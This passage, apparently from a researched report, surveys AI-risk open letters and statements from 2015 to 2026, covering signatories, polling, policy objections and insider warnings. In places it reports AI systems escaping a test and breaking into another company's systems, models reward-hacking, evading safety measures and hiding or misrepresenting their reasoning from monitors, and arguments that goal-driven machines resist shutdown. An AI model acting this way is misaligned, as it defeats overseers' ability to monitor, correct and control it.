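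In a November 2025 debate, published in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Max Tegmark suggested that superintelligence might be judged like a new medicine, with the company having to demonstrate its safety to independent experts who have no money at stake. Scher and colleagues, who wrote their draft treaty partly to show what FLI's prohibition could look like in practice, suggested several possible conditions for ending it, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and a globally monitored project to build it. They thought this might take decades. Their suggestions do not include public support, and the council governing the treaty would at first consist of the United States and China.

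Public buy-in is easier to measure but still hard to define, because a poll, a referendum and a legislative vote could produce different results. FLI also did not specify which public it meant, although a superintelligence built in California would affect people everywhere.

DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that neither condition can be cleanly met, so the prohibition is in effect permanent. The signatories seem to disagree about this. Bengio discussed how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which implies that he expects the conditions can be met. Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, in which case scientists could never honestly agree that it was safe. Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligence completely unnecessary.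 Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, a description that fits the conditions better than the word "prohibition".

### Who signed

The launch signatories were further apart politically than those of any earlier text. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Others included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and the musician will.i.am. Two evangelical leaders, Moore and Walter Kim, also signed, along with Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were the best-known AI researchers.

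In its launch press release, FLI advertised five Nobel laureates: Hinton, the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Beatrice Fihn. Hinton was the only one who won for work on AI. Fihn led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize, but the prize went to the organisation, not to her.

Some signatories had concerns very different from those in the preamble. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had attended the Asilomar conference, objected to products that already existed. He complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads", and said this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence.

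The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and argued that this breadth showed opinions were changing. The group was broad, but first-time signatories may have held the same opinion for years, so the list alone cannot show that opinions changed.

### Company leaders

The heads of the leading American AI companies are not among the signatories that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has publicised. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, and FLI would very likely have publicised their signatures if they had signed this one too. FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* named two AI executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, and mentioned researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Mostaque had left Stability AI the year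 before. FLI did not give Zhang's employer, but the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai has the same name. If he is the same man, at least one serving head of a company that trains large language models called for the prohibition.

Z.ai, as a company, also endorsed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025, a month before FLI's statement (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). The call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it, and to enforce those limits. The campaign offers examples, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but does not ask signatories to endorse any particular one. The text mentions engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the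 loss of human control, but not extinction. Only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" may sign, and the list has a little over 300 individuals. Many of them also signed FLI's statement, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Robinson and Fry. The red lines call also has senior signatories from frontier companies: OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. It is easier for them to endorse limits that governments have yet to choose than a prohibition on what their employers are trying to build. In September 2026, three months before the deadline, Aguirre welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but said that the situation required practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

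### The growing count

The statement gathered signatures much faster than the pause letter had. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signatories on the first day, and there were over 15,000 by that evening. Within days the number was 32,214, and CAIS soon reported over 50,000. FLI's newsletter from about the end of October put the total at "almost 65,000" in the text and "over 65,000" in the headline.

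After that, FLI's two counters diverge. The statement's site showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, so about nine in ten of them came in roughly the first ten days. The counter on FLI's main site had already reached 134,015 in February 2026 and showed the same number in June, the latest count available, which suggests that FLI had stopped updating it. The higher total may include signatures from petitions that other groups ran, or the lower one may be out of date. Neither total is good evidence of expert opinion, since anyone could sign.

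### The poll

FLI published a poll with the statement, with the headline result that 64% of Americans did not want superhuman AI until it was proven safe. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains the full results. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. It reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, which covers only chance variation in who was sampled. People who join panels or answer surveys by text may also differ from those who do not.

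The 64% consists of about 30% of respondents who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and about 34% who would allow it only after someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. FLI's statement matches the second group's view. Another 16% were ambivalent, and 16% accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

Only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", and Tegmark concluded in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes people who were unsure and the roughly 11% who were content to leave development to normal business processes. Companies were already racing in the normal course of business, so that 11% can hardly count as opponents of the race.

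Few respondents had probably thought much about superhuman AI before, so Bryson Gillette described it to them as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bryson Gillette added that, according to many AI researchers, such systems might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description was balanced in one respect, as it included both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". Respondents also rated lists of possible benefits and harms. Potential extinction was considered a good reason not to develop superhuman AI by 66% of respondents, but 65% said the same about the concentration of power, and 67% considered solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop it.

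Some respondents seem to have agreed with whatever the firm put to them. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, the most popular approach in that group, so some must have supported both.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), respondents who know more about AI tend to want tighter safeguards. Among those with high scores on a knowledge test, 72% wanted no superhuman AI until it was safe, or none ever, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But the test partly measured worry, because its correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and that it can already act to prevent people from shutting it down. Respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were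 more relaxed about development.

The poll shows that most Americans, when given a short description, were reluctant to let companies build superintelligence under current conditions. It is much weaker evidence of how firmly they held that opinion or what they would give up for it.

### What a signature commits someone to

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explained what he took signing to mean. He had refused to sign the pause letter but had signed the CAIS sentence, and he placed the new statement between the two. On his reading, signatories believe that nobody should be allowed, under anything like present conditions, to take an action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. In his view, they are not asking for a pause now or an end to ordinary AI. He did not think anyone could ever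 prove a superintelligence safe, so he took the statement's safety condition to mean reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

He pointed out that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence for years. If they were right, a sensible version of the prohibition would barely affect AI companies in the meantime. The argument is weaker for people who expect superintelligence soon. If the next large model might be able to design its own successors, training it could already have a "substantial chance" of leading to superintelligence, and the prohibition would amount to a pause. One signatory who commented on Mowshowitz's post wanted the prohibition to cover AGI too, arguing that anyone with a true AGI could make it superintelligent by adding hardware.

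### The objection that nobody can define it

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that a ban would require a law that defined superintelligence. In the debate with Tegmark, he imagined a system that had solved the unsolved problems in mathematics, sped up AI research, and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without the dangers Tegmark feared, but a ban would outlaw it under many definitions of superintelligence. He suspected that in practice regulators would allow GPT-6 and then ban GPT-7 because it seemed too frightening.

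Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. Regulators would list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and each company would have to show that its system was sufficiently unlikely to cause them. His model was nuclear regulation, which he said requires reactor designers to calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. He also cited thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, but got the history wrong. The actual history supports his case for regulators, because American regulators had refused to approve the drug and most of its victims were in other countries.

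Ball noted that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system for powerful AI in general. This solves the problem of defining superintelligence, but it is a different proposal from the one people had signed, and it would affect many more systems. Ball feared that such a regulator would not limit itself to preventing catastrophes. Professions threatened by AI would press it to reject models that eliminate jobs, and the public would lose useful technology.

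Ball's argument was weaker when Tegmark asked whether a company that built superintelligence should be free to release it. Ball replied that companies are already liable for harm they cause through recklessness. "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Tegmark asked. Ball conceded that liability wouldn't help in that case and that extreme risks are a classic reason for other kinds of public policy, but he considered extinction much less likely than Tegmark did.

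Scott Alexander defended vagueness, arguing that people can first establish that many of them care about something and then work out a plan. Tegmark made the same point using the example of child labour, which campaigners wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He also said he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed superintelligence for ever, because he was worried about how research could continue "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement. He supposed that the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball.

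### The objection that enforcement concentrates power

Ball's more serious objection was that a ban would create a monopoly. He argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of superintelligence to learn whether it is safe, and that under a ban only an approved group, perhaps a global cartel of governments, could do so. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

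Mowshowitz disagreed that the only options were building superintelligence as soon as possible or giving one global body unchecked power. He reported another commentator's reply that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power in this way.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows that enforcement could nevertheless be very intrusive. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict some AI research and check on the researchers through interviews, informants and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, in three years a task that needs 16 chips today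 would need less than one, and inspectors could not watch every computer.

They admit that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade those who, like Krishnan, think it is distant, because in their view the surveillance would start immediately and the benefit might never come.

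### The objection that rivals would not stop

Ball also doubted that countries would cooperate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, they estimate that another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want a global agreement backed by export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures, but concede that the political will for it does not exist.

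Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, repeated FLI's 2023 argument that nobody "wins" such a race. He pointed out that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That precedent shows the two governments can agree about AI, but they gave up little by agreeing. Neither had much reason to want AI in charge of its missiles, whereas many people in both countries want the most powerful AI.

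Scher and colleagues would start with smaller steps, such as transparency and confidence-building measures between governments. The AI company employees who called for a slowdown in July 2026 wanted help with this kind of preparation. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

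## Signatures from inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies know things about unreleased models that outsiders do not, and many of them will get rich if their companies do well. Their signatures on a warning could therefore deserve more or less weight than a professor's. The argument over how much weight to give them began in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

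### The self-interest charge

Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) complained that some signatories were making money from the products they warned about. Some critics concluded that the warning was an advertisement. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had already argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in Altman's position. An essay in the magazine Undark explained that such warnings might work as marketing because people who think AI could end human existence will also think that it has enormous potential and that the scientists building it do important work.

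Others suspected that the companies wanted to shape their own rules. The Los Angeles Times recalled that Facebook and other social media companies had asked for regulation and then were consulted when legislators wrote the laws. The Atlantic reported that in the several weeks before the statement, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had called, before Congress and in Europe, for limited regulation. Critics told the magazine that the companies' proposals looked "defanged and self-serving".

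Neither charge implies that the warning is false, since people can profit from saying what they believe. But if Altman had a commercial reason to sign whether or not he was worried, his signature is weak evidence that he was.

One reply is that Hinton, Bengio and over a hundred professors of AI also signed, and most of them had no company to advertise. The worry is therefore unlikely to have begun as marketing, but this doesn't show why the company heads signed. The Undark essay also suggested that academics stood to gain, because efforts to reduce extinction risk would lead to workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories. That is a poor explanation for Hinton's signature, since he had just left a job at Google.

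A chief executive who says AI could kill everyone may frighten customers and attract regulators, so signing may be some evidence of sincerity. The risk was low in May 2023, however, because the statement asked for no particular measure. The companies' later actions are better evidence.

OpenAI's lobbying supports part of the charge. In September 2026 Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that wanted strict rules to burden smaller rivals would have had less reason to fight these proposals. OpenAI acted more like the companies The Atlantic's critics described, which wanted rules too weak to bind them.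 Others in the industry argued for speed. Just after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

The companies have also taken steps they would not need to take for advertising. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and it paused part of its work on new models. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that in September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But OpenAI paused only after an embarrassing break-in, and it released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. The company heads probably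 meant what they signed, but they did not interrupt their business for long.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". They complained that the companies had little obligation to share what they knew about these risks, and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking up. Whistleblower laws offered little protection because they focus on illegal activity, and governments did not yet regulate many of these risks.

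The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have already earned.
- It will give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- It will let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

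Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter from outside the companies.

The anonymous signatures suggest that signing was risky, and OpenAI's contracts show why. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about clauses that barred employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They said that departing employees who broke this rule would lose all the equity they had earned. They also told Altman that the letter's signatories had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but those words are not in the letter, which concerns AI companies in general. Saunders (2024), a signatory speaking for himself, did testify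 to the US Senate that he had resigned from OpenAI because he "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves.

The thirteen people who signed the letter cannot represent the staff of several large companies. Marketing is still a poor explanation for the letter, because the signers wanted the companies to face more criticism and some of them had money or jobs to lose.

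### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, far more employees signed a milder text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The signatories wrote that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They said that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the frontier. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately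 pace" automated AI development.

They did not say what the tools would be. Nolan reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could confirm a slowdown was happening and bind them all to the same rules. Some experts suggested an international deal like those on nuclear arms control.

The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a standard problem in game theory. Each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. An employee who sees the industry this way can, without contradiction, want everyone to slow down and still help one company race, though this belief also suits people who want to keep their jobs.

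*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the list had 1,134 names on the first day. The list soon reached 1,171 names and had 1,224 a day after release. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and the start-up Thinking Machines (John Schulman). Altman and Hassabis were not among the names the organisers put first.

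Signing this statement took less courage than signing the 2024 letter. Anthropic had already called in June for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Employees of either company who signed were therefore agreeing with their employer. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may have feared consequences at work, and others may have disliked publicity.

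### What share of staff signed

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026) reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each company's staff who signed. Trask divided the number of signatures from each company on the first evening by its headcount on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
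| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

Trask counted signatures by searching the statement's page for company names. He may have counted some people twice, because the page repeats the employers of those who left comments. On the same day, Akrolsmir found 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, which lowers the shares only slightly. The Google figure has a bigger problem, because its denominator seems to cover DeepMind alone while the signatories include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so its company-wide share is below 0.2%, and DeepMind's own share is somewhere under 1.9%.

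These percentages are closer to a minimum level of support than to an estimate of it. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been busy, cautious or unaware of the statement, or wanted something stronger. The percentages also cover all staff, not just researchers. The signatories include a recruiter and a public-sector salesman, and the headcounts include many people in similar jobs. Mowshowitz thought far more than 4% of the best-known researchers had signed. That is probably right, given how many chief scientists are on the list, but nobody has published a headcount of researchers to check it against.

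### The option to slow down

Mowshowitz thought the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatories. People could sign if they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, even if they thought it was too early for one. The organisers wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human survival or use the word "extinction".

As a result, people with opposing views signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

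Dean Ball signed too, although he had opposed the October 2025 superintelligence statement. He had since joined OpenAI, which may have influenced him, but his reasons fit his earlier objections. He did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, and thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

Several news outlets missed the distinction. ABC7 ran a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but the signatories had not called for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

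Nate Soares of MIRI thought the vagueness hid how worried some signatories were. He suspected that the phrase "emerging risks" would make the public think of AI models hacking other companies, while signatories could take it to include the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get many signatures. If they are right, the list is good evidence that many employees want governments to prepare, but weak evidence of how many of them fear extinction.

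### Criticism from China

An international effort to slow AI down would need China. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, July 2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. China had just launched its own organisation for AI cooperation with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy.

Harsher criticism came in September, but it was aimed at Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which is easy to confuse with the employees' statement. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Also in the Global Times, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) reported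 Chinese experts' view that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China.

The criticism of the essay had some basis, because Amodei had also called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States limited China's computing power. The July statement contains no such restrictions and does not mention China. Still, a worldwide limit agreed while American companies were ahead could help preserve their lead, so a Chinese official might distrust that request too.

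By December, Chinese advisers were rejecting the idea of a slowdown itself. According to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026), Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". But Xi Jinping had said in July that countries must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) presents this and similar remarks as evidence that China would negotiate. MIRI staff had drafted a treaty that depends on Chinese participation, so they had a reason to look for hopeful signs.

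American leaders were no keener. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

### Individual warnings in September 2026

In September, several insiders made statements of their own that were much stronger than the July one. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that no AI laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

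On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quoted him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon did not call their safety work fake but thought it inadequate to the pressure on it. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, reported his view that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory.

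Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is the clearest case of an insider giving up money before warning the public. It answers the charge of self-interest against him, though not against the colleagues who stayed. He had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier, so at least one signatory held a much darker view than its mild wording suggests.

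Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found such responses more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger's position is consistent if he thinks that companies will build these systems anyway and that he can make them safer. His statement is hard to see as marketing, because admitting that there is no plan would reassure few customers.

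Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wrote as he was joining OpenAI's non-profit board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could still reduce it, and he asked outsiders to judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Hubinger's figure, by contrast, is for extinction within a decade.

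### Fears about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her article drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

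The sources described two technical reasons for the fear. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write before acting, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version. If the sources are right, employees who test these models have evidence that outside researchers lack.

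Mills did not say how many employees she meant by "many", and people who talk to reporters about safety are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so her report is weaker evidence than a list of names of how common the fear is. But because the employees were anonymous, they were unlikely to be seeking personal publicity. Critics had suggested in 2023 that rumours of models too powerful to release might impress investors, but employees also told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

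OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also objected to reserving the strongest models for the companies' own use, because "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

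## Who declined to sign, and why

Most of the well-known people who refused one of the five texts signed another. The table covers eleven prominent signatories and refusers. The 2015 column uses the names shown on the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter, and the May 2023 column uses the Center for AI Safety's list as of October 2024. "No" means that the person publicly refused, or that organisers, reporters or a published list show that they did not sign. "Unconfirmed" means that the person is not known to have signed but could be in a list of thousands.

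| Person | Research letter, 2015 | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Unconfirmed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yann LeCun | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unconfirmed |
| Andrew Ng | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | No | Unconfirmed |
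| Sam Altman | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | Yes | No |
| Demis Hassabis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Dario Amodei | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gary Marcus | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | No | Unconfirmed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Probably | No | Yes | Unconfirmed |

Bengio and Russell signed all of the texts, and Ng is the only one of the eleven people without a confirmed signature on any of them. LeCun signed when FLI was asking for research and good conduct, but refused to sign either the pause letter or the extinction statement in 2023. Musk and Marcus signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, while Hinton, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Yudkowsky signed the statement but not the letter. Someone's view of the danger therefore doesn't reliably predict whether they wanted this particular pause.

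Some lists wrongly name Hinton as a signatory of the pause letter. The physicist John Hopfield, who later shared a Nobel Prize with him, did sign it.

### Rejecting the premise

After someone forged his signature on the pause letter, LeCun wrote on Twitter that he had not signed it and disagreed with its premise. He and Ng explained their objections on 7 April 2023 in an online conversation called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*. Both accepted government regulation of products that use AI, but they objected to slowing research because they expected research to make those products better and safer.

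LeCun has since compared regulating superhuman AI to regulating transatlantic jet travel in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet engine. Engineers made jets safe by building them, watching them fail and improving them over decades, and he expects AI to become safe the same way. He argues that the first systems with anything like animal intelligence will be weak and that people will have time to add safeguards.

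The comparison to jets works only if early AI failures are small. A jet crash kills the people on board, but investigators can study the wreckage. Those who fear extinction think a sufficiently capable system might fail once in a way that leaves nobody able to correct it. LeCun replies that no system will go from harmless to unstoppable without passing through many stages. Much of the disagreement is about how fast a system would pass through those stages, which neither side can settle by analogy.

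LeCun also argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans want power and fear death because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that nobody needs to build those drives into a machine.

Russell argues that a machine doesn't need human instincts to resist being shut down. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist, which the 2015 research document described: it can't achieve its goal if it is switched off. When he and LeCun argued about this online in 2019, LeCun said that only an incompetent designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards or a way to add more. His reply works for machines whose goals designers write down and can inspect. Developers of language models instead reward behaviour in training and then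 try to find out what the model has learned, and it may have learned to cheat for the reward. LeCun partly agrees, since he doesn't think such models can be made reliably safe. He is optimistic about the systems he wants to replace them with, whose objectives engineers would specify, but the leading companies are not mainly building those.

On the day CAIS released its one-sentence statement, LeCun wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He thought it was premature to discuss making AI safe until somebody had a basic design for one as clever as a dog. That argument looks weaker now, because by July 2026, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. A system that can do that needs safeguards even if it understands the physical world less well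 than a dog does.

Ng had been making a similar point since 2015, when he said he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell proposed a different version of the comparison, in which people are already planning to move the human race to Mars but have not considered what anyone will breathe or eat there. Overpopulation would take generations to develop and would be visible long before it did harm, while a lack of air would do harm quickly and with little warning.

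Ng called the six-month moratorium a terrible idea for two practical reasons. Better models would help people in education, health care and food production, and the letter did not account for the benefits a pause would delay. He also saw no realistic way to stop every team from scaling up its models unless governments stepped in, and he thought that governments pausing a technology they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. The first point is correct, though limited. FLI never estimated the benefits lost to six months of slower progress, and a signatory who thinks the risk is very small should care about that figure.

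Andrew Ng responded to the extinction statement by listing pandemics, climate change and asteroids as existential risks and arguing that AI should go faster because it would help with all of them. The strength of this argument depends on how large the risks are. The philosopher Toby Ord, who signed the CAIS statement, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that asteroids and comets have about a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, and natural pandemics about one in 10,000. If AI could remove both dangers, getting it a year earlier would avoid a risk of roughly one in a million. An equally small increase in the risk from AI would cancel out that benefit. Ord's numbers are educated guesses, and Ng's argument is stronger for engineered pandemics, which Ord considered far more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, although AI might also help someone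 to engineer one.

In December 2023 Ng also wrote in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that he had given GPT-4 access to a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause most of them. GPT-4 never used the function. Ng took this as a sign that existing safety methods work better than the public believes. The test is decent evidence about GPT-4, but hardly any of the signatories had claimed that GPT-4 would kill everyone, and a more capable model might recognise such a crude test.

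### Present harms

A second group of critics was at least as hostile to the AI companies as FLI was. They complained that FLI had directed attention to the wrong dangers.

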